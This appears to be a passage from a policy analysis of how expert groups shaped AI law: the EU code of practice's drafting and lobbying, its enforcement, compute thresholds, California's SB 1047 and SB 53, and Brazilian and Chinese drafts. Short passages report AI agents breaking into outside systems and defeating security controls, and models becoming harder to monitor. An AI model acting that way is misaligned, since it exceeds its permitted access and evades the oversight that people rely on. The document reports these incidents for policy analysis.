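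The code entered the text during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the member states and the Commission settle a law's final wording. The trilogue has no public record, so outsiders can't trace who argued for the code. The law's duties still bind companies, and only the code's way of meeting them is optional, so *Coded for Privileged Access* is only partly right to treat the result as a victory for industry. The report, by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, argues that the negotiators watered down binding duties and left important protections to a voluntary document. Elected politicians did choose to delegate the details, but in the part of the process that voters could see least.

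### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office, a new unit inside the Commission, invited people to help draft the code on 30 July 2024, days before the Act entered into force. It also ran a consultation that drew 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening meeting on 30 September. The Act required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025.

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The others covered how companies identify and assess systemic risks, how they reduce them by technical means, and how they organize themselves to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report on AI safety, chaired the group on technical measures. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report for California's governor, was a vice-chair for transparency. The pool of independent specialists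 is so small that the same people advise several governments, so any blind spot they share could end up in several laws.

Most of the chairs came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. The Law Commission of England and Wales, by contrast, is made up of lawyers who learn about an industry by consulting it. The chairs did not answer to voters, and a majority worked outside the EU at the time, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal.

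| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments |

Before each new version, the chairs took written comments, spoke at a plenary meeting, ran workshops with the companies that make the models, and met members of the European Parliament and national officials. They published no draft between the third and the final text, so the public saw the last changes only when it could no longer influence them.

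The chairs finished almost ten weeks late, which is still fast. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI, and the bodies missed their deadline. They work by consensus, whereas the chairs could adopt rules that most participants disliked and, according to the copyright co-chair, did so.

The speed hurt the quality of the drafting. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to keep the whole text consistent, but never did. The working groups' approaches diverged, and the third draft combined a form for companies to fill in, a section in dense legal prose and a 61-page safety section with drawings and a glossary. The final version has three chapters by separate teams. Lawyers can't easily say whether it is one code or three, which matters because the Act doesn't clearly allow a company to sign only the parts it likes. Elon Musk's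 company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission accepted this.

### One risk, from the first draft to the last

The safety chapter depends on which risks a company must look for. The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, which could occur if a widely used model systematically disadvantaged an ethnic group. The second draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that companies must assess, and created a category of additional risks that they could merely consider.

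Google and Microsoft then sent member states papers asking for the drafters to move discrimination into the optional category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft put discrimination in the optional category, so a company had to check for it only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Civil-society groups protested, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to the commissioner responsible.

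The final text names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is still not on the list, but signatories must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks and consider threats to fundamental rights as part of it. This is somewhat stronger than the third draft and weaker than the first two.

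The identical wording and the timing make it plausible that the companies caused the change, but the drafters also had a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, cheap model can be just as discriminatory as a large one. But the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. The text supported either reading, and on Christiano's division of labor, choosing between them was a decision about ends, which belongs to elected politicians. The AI Office seems to have had a related worry. It inserted a box into the second draft noting that the Act already defines systemic risk and that such questions might fit better in the Office's own guidelines.

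The copyright rules also became softer. By the third draft, "copyright due diligence" on data from third parties had turned into "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Companies resisted outside testing, according to a source at a non-profit, but the final text still requires independent evaluators to test the most advanced models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for qualified evaluators and find none.

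Some of the final wording remains hard to apply. One commitment requires providers to assign four roles for systemic risk within the company: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret this commitment and included a detailed checklist. More careful editing might have made some of this guidance unnecessary, but risk management in AI companies is also young, and a more specific rule might have locked companies into the wrong practice.

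### What a signature does

A company that signs the code can cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act, though the evidence isn't conclusive and the Commission still judges each case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. It can also count adherence in a company's favor when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the same duties in some other way, and should expect more questions. According to Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice compliance tools*, the AI Office promised that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

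These advantages depended on official approval. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. Members of the Parliament commented on each draft but had no vote, and the lead members later called the result an acceptable compromise. National governments had little more influence, because the AI Board did not exist until late 2024 and no national AI authority was operating before the drafting ended.

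The Act offers several other ways to fill in its general duties, and they distribute power quite differently:

| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in this case | Signatories can use it as evidence of compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, by consensus | The law presumes that companies following it comply |
| Common rules | The Commission, if a code fails or is inadequate | Binding on all providers |
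| Template for training-data summaries | The AI Office | Every provider must use it, whether or not it signed the code |
| Delegated act, for example on the compute threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Changes the law itself |

The code is meant to be temporary, a tool for use while outside bodies develop the technical standards (Torchio and Goodger, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, 2025). But when the copyright co-chair wrote about the process, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. Standards are also not obviously more democratic than the code. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission supervises the bodies that write AI standards. In November she asked the Commission to make sure those bodies are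 more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The chairs and the companies had a reason to finish, because if the code had failed, the Commission could have written binding common rules itself, perhaps stricter ones. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, whoever would suffer most if a proposal failed has the weakest bargaining position. By that logic the companies had less power than they seemed to, since they would still have been bound by the Act if they had refused to sign. But the Commission also needed signatures. One civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them, so the drafters would concede just enough to get companies to sign.

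### A legislator who could not amend it

The AI Act requires providers to document how much energy a model uses. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the final code violates the Act's binding text by excusing companies that lack the data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He had already asked the Commission to amend the code, but it answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

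This amounts to an up-or-down vote by officials. It protected the experts' text from last-minute bargaining, a protection that the delegation models would support. It also meant that an elected legislator who found an apparent error could not correct it. Neither could the officials who approved the code, if they read their powers correctly.

Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that reading, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act allows this further step, which would probably make the code the only accepted way to comply, for signatories and non-signatories alike. She closed the inquiry in October 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission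 to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to pursue the Act's aims on energy data. An Ombudsman can recommend changes but can't order them.

### Did the companies have better access?

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. By head count this was true, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organizations, of which at most a few dozen made models. But developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that fifteen of the companies listed for these, nearly half the total, were American. Everyone else met the chairs mainly in large online plenaries. Participants there had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office normally took up the top ten. They could speak only when called on and could not write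 to each other. The organizers held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and according to one participant, they said then that only minor changes were still possible.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly charged that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks. The Commission denied that companies had more access than others. The copyright co-chair acknowledges that developers had special workshops and defends them. The Act provides for developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts may only "support the process". The duties bind only developers, only developers can sign the code, and they know best how the technology works. Any group could ask the chairs for a separate meeting.

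His legal point is strong, but it only redirects the complaint to the trilogue that wrote those words. The argument from knowledge is a good reason for the chairs to question company scientists, but not for keeping the answers from everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received the promised minutes of the workshops. With minutes, outside academics could have pointed out where a company was exaggerating the difficulty of a test.

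The campaigners have good evidence of access but weaker evidence of its effects. They relied on leaked lobbying papers and on insiders, many of them anonymous, and published before the final text existed. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and it refused to sign the final version even after the changes. Its refusal shows that lobbying did not get Meta a text it could accept, but not that the code is strict, since a company can also refuse a mild rule.

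Their second complaint concerned consultants. The Commission had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI, had bought Intellera. The think tank counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants mostly organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments. By summarizing hundreds of comments, they could influence which ones a busy, unpaid chair noticed. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest.

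In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They argued that the Commission should have rejected any contractor with a commercial interest in the rules. The Ombudsman seems to have published no finding on the complaint. She later listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by outside experts who assess bids for EU funding, and the gap between the Act and the code.

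### Who is responsible for the text?

The EU wrote both the Act and the code in a hurry, which the copyright co-chair thinks explains some of the unclear rules, including those on how to approve a code. He also thinks the process blurred responsibility. The chairs wrote the text, the companies signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it, but there was no formal vote and no one controlled all three steps. He argues that the final text already reflected everyone's red lines, since otherwise the signing and approval would have taken longer than three weeks.

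Describing the code as written "by thirteen experts" is somewhat misleading, because the AI Office chose the chairs, designed the consultation, gave the chairs legal advice and worked with them throughout. If the safety chapter proves too weak, the chairs can blame the companies' threats, the companies can say they only signed what experts wrote, and the Commission can say it could only accept or reject the whole code. A voter who dislikes an article of the AI Act can at least look up how members voted on it.

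The secrecy rules make the question harder to settle. Every chair had to sign a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Nobody can study the drafting of the code the way researchers studied American drug panels, using transcripts that showed how each adviser voted. By 2030, companies may have been working under the code's successors for years. Confidentiality may have let the chairs speak more freely to each other and to companies, but five years is a long time to keep conversations about a public rule secret.

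Even so, the co-chair thinks the code has fairly solid input legitimacy, because companies, experts, the Commission and the member states all supported it in the end. That is a generous use of the term, since the support came from participants and officials, and the Parliament, the EU's only directly elected body, could do no more than comment. The AI Office nonetheless chose essentially the same method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content.

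### Enforcement since August 2026

Twenty-six companies signed in the first weeks, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. It is easier to see whether a company has signed than whether it complies, and for the first year the AI Office had no power to penalize companies. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

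The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters some other way. The voluntary code has thus become a standard even for companies that never agreed to it. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than thirty recipients, and that the questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published training-data summaries.

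The requests came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made headlines that summer by breaking into outside systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

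Both companies had signed the code, which requires signatories to report serious incidents. The Commission still asked how many incidents there were, which suggests the reports had not given it a full picture. The Act's definition of a serious incident centers on deaths, serious harm and damage to critical infrastructure, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not have counted. If so, the Act needs a definition that widens as reports come in, as Bommasani and his colleagues advised.

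Several non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November to ask for stronger enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The AI Office has begun hiring for this work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduces a professor known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules would also give the office more time to impose fines, because each of six investigative steps would restart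 the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years.

The code should be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Commission's checklist of October 2026 suggests that for now it prefers to explain the existing wording rather than change it. Neither companies nor the Parliament can easily object to an explanation, so much of what the code requires in practice may come to depend on how the AI Office interprets it.

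### Does the compute threshold still fit?

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so its reach depends on the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations. Negotiators chose that threshold in December 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$, so the threshold was meant to cover only the largest models. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it.

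Whether the threshold is now too low depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify only frontier models, it should rise with the largest training runs. If those have grown about 25-fold since August 2024, the equivalent threshold today would be about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations.

If the threshold should instead catch every model with a certain level of ability, it ought to fall as algorithms improve. Epoch estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, then after 28 months a model needs about

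$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^{28/8}} \approx 9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations to do what once took $10^{25}$. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 300, and leaving the number alone is a compromise between them that nobody chose. No technical expert can decide between the two, because the answer depends on whether the law is about being ahead of other models or about being dangerous. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen is no safer because a better one exists. That speaks for the second reading, but $9 \times 10^{23}$ is not far above the $10^{23}$ that the Commission's guidelines use as a rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. On that reading, the safety chapter would apply to a large share of the industry, including small companies whose models nobody considers dangerous.

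An outdated threshold does less harm under the Act than it would under a law with a rigid cutoff. A company above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. These exceptions depend on somebody noticing the model in time, and a designation based on abilities is impossible until there is a model to test.

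The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the member states object within three months. Elected politicians can therefore veto changes to which companies the safety chapter covers, but not the chapter's requirements.

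## California, Brazil and China: expert proposals handed to lawmakers

Experts in California, Brazil and China have given their proposals to people who could rewrite or ignore them, whereas officials could approve or reject the text written by the chairs of the EU code but not edit it. California is the most instructive case because the same senator wrote bills on the same subject before and after an expert group reported. The same governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

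### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

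*SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, describes the other duties. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers were using them to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model hurt people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

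Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 after objections from industry. He dropped a planned regulatory agency and the criminal penalty for lying to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and later told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Among leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford published an article against it.

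The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, six votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to be based on empirical evidence about where the technology was heading.

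### The governor's experts

Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a group that would supply this evidence. Chayes was a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All 23 people who wrote the report worked at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie.

Newsom chose the advisers himself, and one of them had publicly opposed SB 1047, the bill he was vetoing. By Crawford and Sobel's logic, he therefore had good reason to believe their advice, and legislators who had voted for the bill had less reason to.

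The group published a draft for comment on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some respondents disliked the draft's comparison of AI companies with tobacco and oil companies that had hidden what they knew about their products' dangers, arguing that AI companies already publish far more about risk. Others doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI at all. Everyone who wrote about compute thresholds agreed that they were flawed, but some wanted to keep them anyway and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

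In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their warning against relying on compute alone and added a discussion of protecting whistleblowers who aren't employees. They kept their position on many of the points that commenters had criticized, and summarized the comments without naming the commenters. Outsiders therefore can't tell which changes industry asked for unless a respondent published its own submission. The process was still more balanced than the EU's, where companies had their own workshops with the drafters.

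### From advice to statute

The final report came out on 17 June 2025. At that point Wiener's second bill, SB 53, only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which he had carried over from SB 1047. The state Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0. On 9 July he announced amendments that drew on the report and turned the bill into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Because the Senate voted before these amendments, its unanimous vote is not evidence of support for the transparency duties.

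The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further changes a week later, several of them taken from the report. In September, legislators cut the bill back. The table compares the experts' advice with the bill at these two stages.

| Subject | Experts' advice, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish more about training data, safety, security, testing and use | Publish safety protocols and test results | Publish safety frameworks and summaries of test results |
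| Outside checks | Third-party assessment is essential; protect independent testers from legal threats | Annual audits from 2030 | Companies describe how they use outside testers |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 15 days, but a theft counts only if someone is hurt |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
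| Thresholds | Don't use compute alone; be wary of company size | Compute and $100 million in revenue | Compute, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| Review | Be able to change both the numbers and the measures | The attorney general can redefine who is covered | A state department advises the legislature every year |

The law's opening findings follow the same pattern. The experts listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as the key instruments for transparency. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), repeats that sentence almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations.

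The legislature largely followed the experts on transparency about safety, but left out transparency about where companies get their training data and how people use the finished models. A separate California law already required some disclosure about training data. Legislators also set no standard that a safety framework has to meet, so a company can comply by publishing a weak one.

California's incident reporting rules follow the experts' advice to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, and to start with a narrow definition of an incident. The experts also suggested letting an agency widen that definition as reports came in, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can't change it.

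As the experts had suggested, the whistleblower rules let covered employees report a specific and substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no rule. But most employees don't qualify, and neither do contractors who test models for a company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

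The legislature went against the experts most clearly on the threshold. The experts had warned that a test based on company size could miss a small developer with a powerful model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators adopted a revenue test anyway and then raised it fivefold. Three business associations quoted the warning in a joint letter asking for a law based on model risk instead. They also quoted another passage of the experts' report to argue against detailed disclosure. The report took no side on legislation, and Anthropic cited it in support of the bill.

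The change to the review clause matters most for durability. The July version would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, which economists would call delegation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass another bill to adopt them.

Legislators also had to decide many things that a report on principles left open. They defined a catastrophe, lowering the number of people killed or injured from more than 100 to more than 50. They banned materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and required large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The July version of the bill would have made those assessments public. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to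 $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that has the full set of duties.

### Why the second bill became law

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The legislature had passed both bills, so the outcomes differed because of his decisions.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 explain little of his decision. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, but SB 53, which he later signed, has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so the objection applies to it at least as strongly. He also objected that SB 1047 didn't account for where a system is used, and SB 53 doesn't either.

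SB 53's narrower duties explain more. The bill doesn't prohibit the release of any model or require developers to be able to shut one down, and according to Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Anthropic noted that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading companies already followed, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024. Schwartz and Scott would have expected expert drafters to stick to existing practice, but here the experts asked for more, and elected legislators took much of it out.

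The September cuts are also the best evidence that expert authority did not get the bill passed. If legislators had deferred to the experts, the audits would have been among the last provisions they cut. Instead, the legislature removed them "to address opposition concerns", as the Assembly committee put it, and kept the revenue test that the experts had cautioned against. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

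The experts' report probably gave Newsom a reason to sign the bill more than it persuaded anyone, and the bill's narrow duties probably made it acceptable to him. He had commissioned the experts and publicly thanked them when they reported (Governor of California, 2025). A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill that its author had presented as the work of the governor's own group. His prior consent resembles the undertaking that the Law Commission needs from a minister. Comparing two bills can't prove this explanation, because in the same year the evidence of danger grew, companies published more safety frameworks, and Congress considered overriding state AI laws and then decided against it.

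### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside systems. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law didn't cover the OpenAI break-in, and Wiener called that omission a mistake.

The gap comes from the definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a deceptive model counts only if it tricks its own developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 version also counted a loss of control that harmed someone's finances or property, which might have covered a break-in. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, because it would have required developers to report within 72 hours any autonomous behavior that raised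 the risk of critical harm. The narrow first definition, which the experts had recommended, missed the first kind of incident that people cared about, and no agency had the power to widen it.

There is little public evidence on the rest of the law, because the state doesn't have to publish its first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, calls the law a critical first step. It recommends strengthening the organizations that evaluate models and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Singer and Cuéllar also helped write the 2025 report, so they are partly assessing their own work. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers is now at OpenAI, though neither move shows that a company influenced the text.

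SB 53 has also influenced laws in other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including much lower penalties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with one Illinois has since enacted. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's law is already changing. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent organizations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. He then ordered state agencies to speed up both and to work with experts on further changes. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security controls and attempts to make biological weapons with AI. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies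 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

This time a state agency wrote the report, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four experts: the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, the political theorist Rob Reich and the former White House digital chief Jason Goldman. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations of 18 November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

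Except for the cap, these ideas are close to what the legislature passed in 2024, so elected lawmakers proposed outside audits and a shutdown capability two years before the governor's advisers did. This counts against the assumption that legislators always lag behind experts on technical subjects. It doesn't make SB 1047 a better law, since nobody knows whether its audits would have prevented the break-ins. Events also seem to have influenced Newsom more than advice did, because the 2025 experts had told him that third-party assessment was essential before he signed a law that didn't require it.

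Lawmakers still have to turn the recommendations into a bill. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Brazil's commission of jurists

Brazil's legislators wrote their own AI bill before asking for expert help. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed a short bill that set out broad principles and left most duties to later rules. Many lawyers and civil-society groups thought it gave people too little protection. In early 2022 the Senate set up a commission of 18 jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the text.

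Brazil's commission held hearings, took written comments and studied other countries' laws. In December 2022 it delivered a report of more than 900 pages with a draft bill. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, introduced the draft under his own name in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (AGORA, 2023) begins with the rights of people affected by AI. They could demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and request human review. The jurists proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by the state and manipulative systems that harm people, and listed fourteen high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. A regulator could add to the list after public consultation.

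This is careful work on problems lawyers already knew about, but it contains little on frontier AI. General-purpose systems appear in the chapter on risk only in a requirement that their providers include the intended uses in a preliminary assessment. The commission finished its report within days of ChatGPT's release, so it had no chance to respond. A group made up entirely of jurists was also unlikely to anticipate the change, though the European Commission had technical advisers and its 2021 proposal had the same gap.

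A special Senate committee spent over a year on the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The senators kept the commission's basic design, including the rights, the risk categories and the bans. Their main changes were these:

- They added duties for generative and general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk.
- They required AI developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training.
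- They made the data protection authority the coordinator of a group of sector regulators, where the jurists had left the regulator unnamed.
- They dropped the jurists' strict liability for high-risk systems, under which a company pays for harm even without fault, and referred courts to the existing consumer and civil codes.
- They made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary for many systems.

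Senators also removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list shortly before the vote, to satisfy the opposition. An earlier committee draft had included these systems, though the jurists' proposal had not. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 10 December 2024.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025, with a special committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote while he waited for an agreement with the Senate, and the bill was still in the Chamber in November. If the deputies amend it, it goes back to the Senate, which makes the final decision on their changes. Under the Chamber's rules, bills that came from the Senate don't lapse at the end of a legislature, so the new Congress that meets in February 2027 can continue with it. By then more than four years will have passed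 since the jurists reported, longer than it took for the recommendations of England's Law Commission on self-driving vehicles to become an act.

### China's scholars' drafts

A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, wrote the best-known drafts of a Chinese AI law without waiting for the legislature to ask. It published the first version of its model AI law in August 2023, a second in April 2024 and a third in 2025. The team proposed a single national AI regulator and a "negative list" of risky products and services. Companies would need a licence to develop or offer anything on the list, while most other AI would only have to be registered.

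A rival group led by Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in March 2024. It has no general licensing system but places stricter duties on "critical AI", which includes systems in essential infrastructure and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. It also gives developers more room to train on copyrighted material. The CASS team would check risky AI before it reaches the market, while Zhang's group would mostly supervise it afterwards, a disagreement also found in other countries.

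Drafts that Chinese scholars publish uninvited have no official standing. China's Legislation Law restricts who can submit a bill, mainly to state bodies such as the State Council (the cabinet), though it allows officials to commission experts to write a draft on a specialized subject. Scholars who publish uninvited are trying to influence the officials who will write the actual bill, and they sometimes succeed, but slowly. Zhou Hanhua, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an expert draft of a personal data law in 2006, and China enacted such a law in 2021.

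China's Civil Code is a closer parallel, because it too had rival academic drafts. In the early 2000s Liang Huixing of CASS and Wang Liming of Renmin University each led a team that wrote a complete code. They disagreed publicly over whether rights such as privacy and reputation deserved a separate book. When the legislature's staff began drafting the official code in 2015, they brought in CASS and the China Law Society. Officials and party leaders chose between the scholars' options, and the 2020 code has the separate book that Wang wanted.

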